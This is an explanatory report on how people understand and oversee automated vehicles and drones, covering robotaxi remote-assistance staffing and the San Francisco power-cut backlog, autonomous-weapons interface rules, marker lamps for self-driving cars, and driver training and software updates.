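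For riskier flights, European authorities rely on a method called "specific operations risk assessment" (SORA), which puts a buffer around the planned flight area. A drone that enters the buffer must follow a contingency procedure, such as holding or returning. If it crosses the buffer's outer edge, it must follow an emergency procedure, which typically means ending the flight. An upcoming version of PX4 lets users program both boundaries. The buffer must be at least as wide as the drone's stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*, which is 24 m for a drone that flies at 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Users should add more for wind and position errors, but the software does not check that they have.

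These boundaries protect people on the ground even if no one, including the pilot, understands what mode the drone is in. But they depend on the position estimate. If the estimate is wrong and the software does not detect the error, the drone can cross both boundaries while the map shows it inside them.

### Interfaces for weapons

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), covered semi-autonomous systems and those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It required the operator's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

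The 2023 revision kept this structure and made the first requirement more specific. According to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an interface can meet it by making clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself, which is close to a definition of mode awareness. A display that showed the correct mode but left the operator to work out her own part would not meet the requirement.

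A separate clause, added in 2023, requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the technologies and data sources in a weapon system. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, links the clause to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The clause does not say that the operator must be among those personnel, so the directive separates what the operator must know from what someone else, perhaps an engineer or an auditor, must be able to explain.

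Both clauses state goals, but others must supply the tests. They also apply to *trained* operators, and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. The pilot at Nogales had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. He had completed neither of the two control-handover exercises listed in his training record, one on the ground and one in the air.

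The policy may change again. In July 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The same month, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for updating the directive's definitions because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

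## When the person in charge is somewhere else

The pilot near Nogales sat in a ground station and flew one aircraft. A robotaxi company's remote staff also work far from their vehicles, but each may help dozens of vehicles in a shift without steering any. Passengers usually can't take over, so the vehicle signals these workers when its software can't determine what to do with enough confidence.

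### Driving, advising and watching

| Job | What the person does | Who steers and brakes | Effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Operates the controls over a network | The person | Every correction comes late |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The vehicle | The vehicle may have to wait |
| Fleet monitoring | Watches many vehicles and decides which need help | The vehicle | A problem goes unnoticed for longer |

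In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these jobs their staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise. Tesla lets a person drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort. The person can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph.

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, wrote in a letter that it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road by prompting it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. When Waymo wrote the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training. A person who tells a car when to move at a set steering angle is arguably driving it, so the line between the first two jobs is less clear than the companies suggest.

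Zoox staff monitor the fleet but step in only when a vehicle sends a request. Waymo's assistance agents do not monitor particular vehicles. They answer one request and return to a pool, so they are as unprepared for each new scene as a driver who has been reading a book.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel entrance where a coach is blocking the lane and someone has put out cones. Motional describes what its vehicles do in such a place:

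1. The vehicle recognises that the situation is unusual and comes to a safe stop.
2. It contacts the assistance centre, describes the situation and proposes a plan.
3. An agent looks at the scene through the vehicle's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes.
4. The vehicle checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it judges this safe.

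A Waymo car may send a question to a remote agent while it is still moving, even if it could confidently proceed alone. It resolves most of these questions itself before an agent replies. Waymo says only that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds".

The last step is meant to protect against bad advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But it also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an agent had given the car incorrect information.

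A vehicle can use its own sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear. Checking the agent's answer about what a sign or gesture means is much harder, since the vehicle may have requested help because it could not interpret the sign or gesture itself. The agent's understanding matters most for such questions.

### Late pictures and narrow views

Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Research cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m in that time, and the remote driver's response then has to travel back. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distance is 1.3 m.

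Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second to the Philippines matters little if the agent takes five seconds to answer. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 25 m in that time. Unfamiliarity with local traffic rules may be a better reason to worry about distance. Waymo trains its overseas agents in American road rules but requires only a Philippine driving licence. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional makes a few exceptions for staff with disabilities.

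The agent's view is limited too. A police officer beside the car could step round the coach to see behind it, but the agent has only what the car's sensors pick up. Supervisors of several machines also have to combine camera pictures, status panels and maps. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, explains that such separate views force people to rotate the scene in their heads. For example, if a map has north at the top and the vehicle is heading south, the vehicle's left is on the map's right.

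### How many machines per person

*Fan-out* is an estimate of how many machines one person can handle. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a machine works well without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the person spends on it each time.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, fan-out is (10 + 1) ÷ 1 = 11. After a minute on one machine, the person can spend a minute on each of the other ten before the first needs her again. This assumes that the machines need attention one at a time and that she understands each new scene immediately. If she needs an extra half-minute to understand each scene, each interaction takes 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 7.7.

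Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. If each request takes one minute, agents can keep up only when each vehicle runs for at least 42 minutes between requests. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens, because all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Keeping the same ratio would take about 105 agents, although Waymo says its vehicles request help less often per mile as the software improves.

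Remote driving needs far more people. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses rose steeply when a simulated lorry fleet had fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per vehicle. At that ratio, 3,000 vehicles would need 1,800 remote drivers.

### Why the average fails

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, for one minute. On average, 1,000 ÷ 60 = 16.7 people are busy, so a manager might put 17 on duty. But requests arrive at random, and some come while everyone is busy. Call centres use the *Erlang C* formula to calculate how often this happens, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. If *A* is the average number of busy people and *N* is the number on duty, then

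chance of having to wait = *X* ÷ (sum of *A*ᵏ/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1, plus *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 163 s |
| 20 | 34% | 6 s |
| 25 | 4% | 0.3 s |

Eight extra people nearly eliminate the wait on an ordinary day. But if every vehicle starts requesting help ten times as often, about 167 people are needed to keep up. With 25 on duty, 167 requests arrive in the first minute and the staff answer 25. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting vehicles can't send new requests, but by then about 850 of the 1,000 vehicles are stopped at any given time, and each request keeps a vehicle stopped for about 34 minutes. This assumes that every vehicle stops until it gets an answer.

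Erlang C also assumes that vehicles' requests are independent of each other. That is reasonable when the cause is a badly parked coach, but not when a storm or power cut leads hundreds of vehicles to request the same help. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw (2019) developed a way to staff remote centres for requests that arrive in large batches. Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, and an emergency could leave all of them needing help at once.

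### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests came in a spike, and some cars waited at junctions for answers.

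Waymo (2026) gave the fullest company account in a January filing to the state regulator, reporting that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. City agencies gave their version in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Detects dark signals but no notable problems in the first hours | Firefighters reaching the substation at 2:20 p.m. have to move a Waymo car |
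| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | A stopped car blocks an ambulance sent out at 5:14, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Suspends the service | Dispatchers have been on hold with Waymo about another blocked emergency vehicle |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Parks or recalls its vehicles | Most public reports of stuck vehicles arrive |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including ordinary traffic delays. Cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although Waymo's figure counts stops. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. City records list 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six for the whole of the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes its records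 miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over those eleven hours, fewer than 11 people would have been busy at a time. Even if all the checks had come before Waymo suspended the service, about 20 people would have been enough, and Waymo reported having 70 agents on duty two months later. So the day's total cannot explain the backlog. The requests may have bunched together or taken longer than a minute, and the same agents also served other cities.

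Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which could have slowed answers however many agents were free. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes without its records of when each request arrived and how long it took.

Stuck cars also created more work by adding to the congestion and, in some cases, blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. An agent may give a car a good answer that it cannot use because the robotaxi in front is waiting for a different agent.

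The people trying to clear the streets also had to queue. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency services hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, but the cars had stopped because they were designed to request confirmation. Waymo has acknowledged that it introduced these checks early on, for a smaller operation.

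### Supervising a hundred drones

Wing, a drone delivery company, works with much higher ratios of drones to pilots. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots supervised either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 simulated drones, for an hour each time. They had to spot approaching crewed aircraft on a traffic display and respond to bad weather. The researchers used heart rate, eye movements and other signals to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

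The number of drones made no significant difference to the pilots' overall workload, which generally stayed in the normal range. Their awareness of the situation was good to very good. Adams and colleagues conclude that these results debunk the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

The experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Only six pilots contributed eye-tracking data in the busiest condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Every pilot also worked with the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice with the smaller one. They knew roughly when the weather report would change, and they did not have to talk to ground staff.

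The result is still plausible for Wing's system, because its drones handle most events themselves and the pilot makes decisions for the whole fleet. For example, pausing deliveries in high wind is one decision whether 30 drones are flying or 100. Fan-out assumes that each machine needs its own share of attention, so it is of little use for this kind of work. It becomes relevant again if 20 drones develop different faults.

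Low workload can also mean that a person has missed something. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) measures misses directly. People watch a seven-second clip of moving drones in four colours, one drone vanishes, and they have to report its colour, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The size of the swarm varies between clips, so the experiment can distinguish the effect of a large swarm from that of a sudden change in size. The sudden change is closer to what Waymo's agents experienced. Software could often flag a missing drone, so the task tests how much people can keep track of rather than how they would handle a real failure. Repeating Wing's hour-long trials with unannounced faults, and counting how many the pilots missed, would be more informative than either study alone.

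### Preparing for the next surge

Waymo's changes after the power cut move its robotaxis closer to Wing's arrangement. A sudden rise in questions from cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer questions. One alert about a district is easier to understand than hundreds of separate questions, each with its own picture. But a wrong decision about a district would affect every car in it.

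Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and can call in more people or make fewer robotaxis available. This is probably safer than the fixed ratio of staff to vehicles that a California bill would require (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). A ratio that is sufficient on a quiet afternoon may be too low during a blackout. A fixed ratio would also require the same staffing even for vehicles that seldom need help.

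California rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also issue electronic orders to clear an area. No comparable time limit applies to requests from the vehicles themselves, and at a city hearing in March Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

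Waymo reduced its San Francisco Bay Area fleet before heavy rain forecast for 18 November 2026, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. that day (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A smaller fleet can send fewer simultaneous requests for help to remote agents, but an agent's advice cannot get a car through water that is too deep for it.

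## Lamps that tell other people a vehicle is driving itself

The firefighters who had to move a Waymo car during the San Francisco power cut could see that nobody was driving it. A Level 3 car is harder to judge from outside, because someone sits in the driver's seat even when the car is driving itself. When the commuter answers emails in a traffic jam, a police officer in the next lane sees only a driver who isn't watching the road. Whether the commuter may do this depends on the mode, which only the display behind her steering wheel shows. A lamp on the outside of the car could show the officer the mode too.

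### What a mode lamp is for

Mercedes-Benz has tested lamps that show when a car is driving itself. According to CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz approved to test special marker lights for automated driving*, they help police work out whether the driver is allowed to do something other than drive. The German motoring club ADAC wants a uniform lamp so that other road users do not expect an answer to their gestures. When someone waves a car through at a narrow junction, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film. A Japanese proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), adds that the lamps would help emergency vehicles get through traffic.

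A mode lamp shows whether a vehicle is driving itself, whereas a signal of intent shows what it is about to do. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests both on the same car. A cyan band on the bumper glows steadily while the car drives itself. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, the band changes to a pattern that sweeps inwards, and once the car has stopped, the car projects a green zebra crossing onto the road. Only the steady glow is a mode lamp. A pedestrian who takes it to mean that the car has detected her is making a dangerous mistake, because the glow stays on even if the software has missed her.

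### Why turquoise

Nevada officials were debating an external signal in 2011, when the state was writing rules for automated driving. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, recalls that Bruce Breslow, the head of the motor vehicle department, named it the "Bresbulb". SAE published the first detailed specification, recommended practice J3134, in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025 as *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*. It gives guidelines for how the lamps should perform, where they go and when they switch on. It is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it.

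J3134 describes a turquoise lamp. Mercedes-Benz's main reasons for the colour are that people detect it quickly and that no traffic light, emergency vehicle or existing car lamp uses it. Because turquoise has no established meaning in traffic, people have to learn what it means, and Smith doubts that the public associates it with automated driving yet.

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker allowed to use the lamps, in California and Nevada, as Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024) reported. California allowed tests for an initial two years. Nevada's permit also covered production cars from model year 2026, according to YugaTech's *Mercedes-Benz will use turquoise colored lights during autonomous driving*. In March 2025, Germany granted a test permit that runs until July 2028 (Mercedes-Benz, 2025). The company has since paused the Level 3 system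 whose status the lamps were meant to show.

### Blue lamps on cars that still need a driver

China nearly adopted turquoise as the official color for these lamps. In October 2023, UN lighting experts watched a demonstration car whose lamps followed both J3134 and a Chinese draft standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023). The Chinese authorities then removed the lamp from the final standard, Driving Vision News reports.

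Chinese carmakers had meanwhile started fitting blue lamps to cars with driver assistance. Li Auto introduced them in 2022 and others copied the idea, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026). Smith found, in a Chinese shopping mall, turquoise lamps on Level 2 cars from more than one manufacturer. He warns that this makes the colour useless to the police. If an officer sees a lit lamp and a sleeping driver, the answer to whether the driver should be awake is "maybe no but also maybe yes". In 2026 the answer was usually yes, because Level 2 cars vastly outnumbered Level 3 cars in China.

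From 27 July 2026, China's industry ministry stopped approving new models with the blue lamps. TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights* (2026) reported that officials were still deciding what to do about cars already sold. According to Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026), China's national committee for automotive standards was concerned that the lamps dazzle people at night and that other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that has them or follow it too closely. Sixth Tone notes that some manufacturers had also built the lamps into the turn signals, which could then glow blue.

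Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, said drivers cut in because they see the blue lamp and assume the car will brake by itself. The evidence for this is anecdotal, but if he is right, these drivers understood what the lamp meant, and better public education would make the problem worse.

### What the UN draft contains

A task force of the UN's working party on vehicle lighting, TF AVSR, is writing a regulation on "ADS marker lamps". An ADS is an automated driving system of Level 3 or higher. TF AVSR (2025) presented an outline in October 2025. The working party's chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association supported making the lamps visible from all around the vehicle, so that pedestrians as well as police can see them.

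GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), draft specifications from an international group of lighting experts, supplied the missing figures in June. Front and rear lamps would be compulsory on cars, buses and lorries, and the vehicle's length would determine whether it needed side lamps. The draft sets brightness in candela (cd), a unit of light intensity in a given direction.

| Lamp | By day | At night |
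|---|---|---|
| Front | 50 to 300 cd | 10 to 125 cd |
| Rear | 20 to 120 cd | 4 to 42 cd |

The lower night levels reduce the glare that concerned the Chinese committee. The light reaching a driver's eyes is the lamp's intensity divided by the square of the distance. Ten metres behind a rear lamp at its daytime maximum, a driver receives 120 ÷ 10² = 1.2 lux, several times as bright as moonlight. At the night maximum, the driver receives 0.42 lux.

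The lamps would switch on automatically, and only while the automated system is driving. The draft prohibits a manual switch, which a driver could use to light the lamps and fool the police while texting at the wheel, or to turn the lamps off to stop other drivers from cutting in.

A later version, which GTB submitted in September, applies to vehicles only "if fitted" with the lamps and tentatively confirms that countries may ban them. The task force's chair proposed that a car should keep its lamps off in any country that does not allow them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps*. Under another version that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, cars would switch them on only in countries that require them. Either rule would require a car to know which country it is in, but the two differ on countries that permit the lamps without requiring them. On a drive from Germany into a neighbouring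 country, the lamps could turn off at the border even though the car was still driving itself.

### What governments still dispute

The working party discussed the first full draft in October 2026. Japan wanted to finish it without delay. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the turquoise colour and suggested consulting WP.1, the UN forum responsible for road traffic rules. TF AVSR had already asked in April whether the lamps might conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which covers vehicle lights. The colour is the only part of the design that everyone else has built on, so changing it now would mean redoing much of the rest.

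Whether the lamps may pulse is also an open question. Japan's proposal rules out flashing, which seems wise because a pulsing lamp beside an indicator could hide the indicator. Another open question is whether a marker lamp may replace the daytime running lamp to save space. On the current figures it could not, because a marker lamp may not exceed 300 cd and a daytime running lamp must reach at least 400 cd.

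A long trailer hides the lamps on the lorry that pulls it. Japan, France and the carmakers' association OICA want trailers to be included. In November, GTB proposed folding reflective markers that need no wiring and fit any trailer, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Somebody would have to unfold them by hand, so they would still signal automated driving if a person took over during the journey. The draft bans manual switches on lamps to prevent this kind of false signal.

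The task force was due to discuss these points on 26 November 2026, and the working party has asked it to submit an official document for the next session. In 2025, Japan had urged the working party to have the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, in time for the new regulation on automated driving (UN Regulation 185). The rules were not ready by then, so cars approved under Regulation 185 may be on sale before countries agree on a lamp.

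In the United States, NHTSA separately proposed in October 2026 to allow four to eight steady cyan lamps on automated vehicles, based on J3134. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the evidence too limited to make the lamps compulsory. Comments on the proposal closed on 25 November.

The American proposal could clash with the UN drafts in two places. Japan's version lets a lamp share a housing with the turn indicator if the lamp goes out on the side where the indicator is flashing. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that NHTSA would require all the lamps to switch on and off together and to stay visually separate from other lights. The proposals may also differ during a takeover request. The UN drafts keep the lamps on while the system drives, including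 the ten seconds in which the commuter puts her phone away, whereas NHTSA's lamps would go out as soon as somebody in the car is expected to monitor the road. That could be when the request starts.

### Whether the lamps change what people do

The closest thing to a test of the lamps in real traffic comes from Mercedes-Benz. Betz, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *ADS Marker Lamps*, ran specially equipped cars on public roads in the United States and Germany and watched how other people behaved around them. They found that the lamps did not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk, but did not show that anybody understood them. All five researchers worked for the company. Their finding also differs from the Chinese reports of cutting in, perhaps because few American or German drivers knew what the colour meant.

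China submitted a much larger questionnaire survey to the task force in November, with 4,865 respondents in 26 provinces. GlobalAutoRegs gives the main results:

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Support fitting marker lamps to automated vehicles | 83.6% |
| Accept a higher vehicle price | 26.1% |
| Pedestrians who hesitate on seeing an automated vehicle | 72.3% |
| Drivers who would change lanes to keep away | 64.0% |
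| Cyclists who would slow down | 78.1% |

These questionnaire answers suggest the opposite of the complaints about cutting in. Both can be true, since the drivers who would not keep away include anyone who might exploit the gap. People may also be more polite in a questionnaire than in a traffic jam. Either way, the lamp would affect how people drive. If most drivers change lanes when they see one, a motorway with many automated cars would have many more lane changes, each with a small risk. Researchers could measure the effect by switching the lamps on and off at random on the same cars and counting how often other drivers cut in, follow closely or move away.

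Signals of intent have produced stronger results, though mostly in artificial settings. A Korean government project found that messages projected onto the road cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When the message indicated that the vehicle was yielding, every participant decided to cross. Such a strong response is also a reason for caution, because the message gives no information about a second car approaching in the next lane.

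### Why movement may be enough for pedestrians

Pedestrians judge a vehicle mainly by whether it slows, stops or edges forward, according to *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications on external signals. In early trials, a "ghost driver" hid in the driving seat so that the car looked empty, and people largely relied on the same cues. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the pattern, speed and size of a moving light on the vehicle. Faster animations made people less willing to cross, but mainly when the car held a constant speed or was still some way off. Once it was braking, people decided mostly by its movement.

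So a light helps pedestrians most when they can't easily tell from the car's movement what it will do, and least when the car is plainly stopping. Tran and colleagues also found that studies in virtual reality tend to show clear benefits, while those with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give mixed results. They considered a meta-analysis but dropped the idea because studies measured different things under the same name. After a decade of work, researchers still disagree about whether the signals are necessary. Robotaxi companies have not agreed on an approach either. Waymo has tried a display in a dome on the roof, while most Chinese fleets appear to have no dedicated display.

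This argument is convincing for signals of intent but doesn't apply to mode lamps. An officer can't tell from a car's movement whether the person inside is allowed to read, since Level 2 and Level 3 cars follow their lane in much the same way. Similarly, a firefighter at a crash can't tell by looking at a stationary car whether its software might still drive it away, and a lit lamp would warn her of that risk.

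People could rely on a dark lamp only if the rules specified whether lamps stay lit when a vehicle stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) reports that the task force was still asking governments in July whether the lamps should work on parked vehicles. A Level 3 car that has stopped because nobody took over switches its system off, so its lamps should go dark. A robotaxi waiting for a remote agent's answer has also stopped, but it may move as soon as the answer arrives.

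A lamp that serves mainly police and emergency crews could be simpler than one meant to reassure pedestrians. It would need no animation and only modest brightness, and it could go on the rear and sides, where an officer in traffic is most likely to see it. But everyone else would also see a lamp bright enough for the police, including drivers looking for a gap in traffic.

### Lights and radio signals from drones

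People on the ground have even less information about a drone, since it has no cabin to look into. American rules require a small commercial drone flying at night to have a flashing anti-collision light visible for three miles. European rules require a flashing green light at night for everyday drone flights, which helps people tell a drone from a crewed aircraft. These lights show that a drone is present but don't indicate which mode it is in.

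*Remote ID* works like a number plate sent by radio. The FAA requires most registered drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the location of the control station or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive this with a suitable phone app, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner. A police officer can use the broadcast to find the pilot and ask what the drone is doing, but this doesn't work if the pilot is supervising a delivery fleet from another city. The broadcast can include an emergency status, but it does not indicate whether a person is steering or the drone is flying home by itself after losing its link.

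## Training, manuals and product names

A turquoise mode indicator lamp is useless to someone who has never heard of it, and dashboard symbols don't help a driver much until she learns what they mean. A police force can add the lamps to its training courses, but most drivers have to teach themselves.

The commuter probably first heard of her car's automation in an advertisement, then saw its name on the order form. At delivery, a salesperson may have spent a few minutes explaining it. She also got a manual, but Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, cites studies showing that manuals are too technical and abstract to train drivers well, so few people use them. That leaves trial and error on the road, which works for everyday things, such as which button starts the system, but is a poor way to learn whether the car brakes for a stationary lorry,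 because the first error could kill her.

### Owners who don't know what they own

Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, asked whether drivers know which assistance systems their cars have. They surveyed 1,487 Americans who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. According to a Consumer Reports catalogue, every car came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, so the right answer was always yes. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and ticked reasons for it.

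For adaptive cruise control, 17.1 percent wrongly said their car didn't have it, compared with 29.4 percent for lane keeping. Yet people were slightly more confident in their answers about lane keeping, with 77.5 percent very or fully confident, against 73.4 percent for cruise control.

Owners of newer cars did better. The share who knew that they had lane keeping rose from about 61 percent for 2021 models to over 90 percent for 2025 models. People who had used their car for longer were more confident, but their answers were not statistically significantly more accurate. This suggests that drivers may not learn by experience, although the survey compared different owners at one point in time rather than following the same owners.

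Those who were confident and right mostly said they had used the system. Many also mentioned a dealer's explanation, the manual or clear feedback from the car. Those who were confident and wrong mentioned use and dealers less often. People who were right but unsure often complained about confusing names. The link with use is partly true by definition, since anyone who has used lane keeping knows the car has it.

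The survey measured people's knowledge and confidence but did not test their driving or their understanding of the systems' limits. Because every car had both systems, somebody who answered yes to everything would have scored perfectly. The survey therefore could not detect people who think their car has a system it lacks, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that salespeople follow a short script in which they check on the car's screen which systems it has, switch each one on once, and explain two of its limits. People who buy second-hand or hire a car would miss this introduction, so the car could offer its own short demonstration on the first suitable road. Nobody has yet shown that either idea would have improved the survey's results.

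### What teaching changes

Forster and colleagues (2019) gave each of 24 people a general description of the automation, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial before they drove in a simulator. The manual and the tutorial both led to better understanding and operation of the system than the description did. The researchers tested people soon after the teaching, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. People in an experiment also read the manual because a researcher asks them to, so the main advantage of a tutorial may be that a car can show it to the driver.

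Mohammad and colleagues cite two further experiments in which an introduction inside the car improved people's understanding and use of the automation. They also cite Gaspar and colleagues (2021), who found that an accurate understanding helped drivers keep safer distances and respond faster in some situations. Lenneman and colleagues (2020), whom they cite as well, found that people who were misinformed but confident made more lapses and errors in everyday driving. An introduction that raises drivers' confidence more than the accuracy of their understanding could therefore do harm.

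Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people drive on a simulated motorway with adaptive cruise control three times in six weeks. One group first read a correct description of the system, another read a version that left out the system's problems, and a third read about extra problems that never occurred. As they drove, all three groups came to understand the system more accurately. The group that had not read about the problems trusted the system less after each drive, and its trust did not recover. Being honest about a system's problems may therefore be better for carmakers than they fear.

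But limits that people had read about and never encountered tended to fade from their mental model of the system. This is probably the most important result for safety, because drivers rarely encounter the limits that kill people. A driver may learn at delivery that her car can miss a stationary lorry, then come to believe that it can't after a year of commuting in which it misses nothing. Remembering the limit may not be enough either, since some drivers in Victor's test-track study crashed even though the researchers had explained the system's limitations to them.

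### When an update changes the lesson

A software update can also make what drivers correctly learned wrong. In the invented car with the Assist and Auto modes, braking in Auto on a well-marked road switched the car to Assist, which kept steering. Suppose an update to cars already on the road makes braking always switch everything off. A new buyer could learn this simpler rule easily, but an existing owner will still expect the car to steer after she brakes.

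Engineers could find such cases before release by using Heymann and Degani's check to run the new machine alongside the old user model. They would then need to explain each mismatch in the update notice or leave the logic unchanged.

China has regulated update notices since February 2025. According to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, manufacturers must tell users what an update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable during installation. They must get the user's confirmation before the update and report the result afterwards. They must also file every update with the authorities, and updates to autonomous driving functions need a permit.

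Tapping "confirm" on an update is weak evidence that a driver has learned what changed. The driver may just want to finish the update, and other people may drive the same car. It would be safer to explain a change in mode logic the first time each driver tries to use that mode.

In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the country's market regulator proposed a rule that would go further. It would forbid manufacturers to release software versions they had not tested sufficiently, and would single out companies that update often for inspection. Frequent updates force drivers to keep relearning the system, but they can also fix dangerous faults, as Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall was meant to do.

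### How professionals learn

Airline pilots need a separate qualification for each type of aircraft, and European airlines usually test them in a simulator every six months. The simulator gives them regular practice with rare failures, which commuters don't get from everyday driving. Even so, most of the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's study made mistakes with the automation. If such intensive training leaves gaps in pilots' understanding, a tutorial in a car will leave more, although the car has fewer modes to learn.

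Test drivers get less training than pilots but far more than owners. California requires companies to teach them what the automated system can and cannot do, and to train them behind the wheel. This training helps them predict where the software will perform poorly, but it doesn't keep them attentive, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed.

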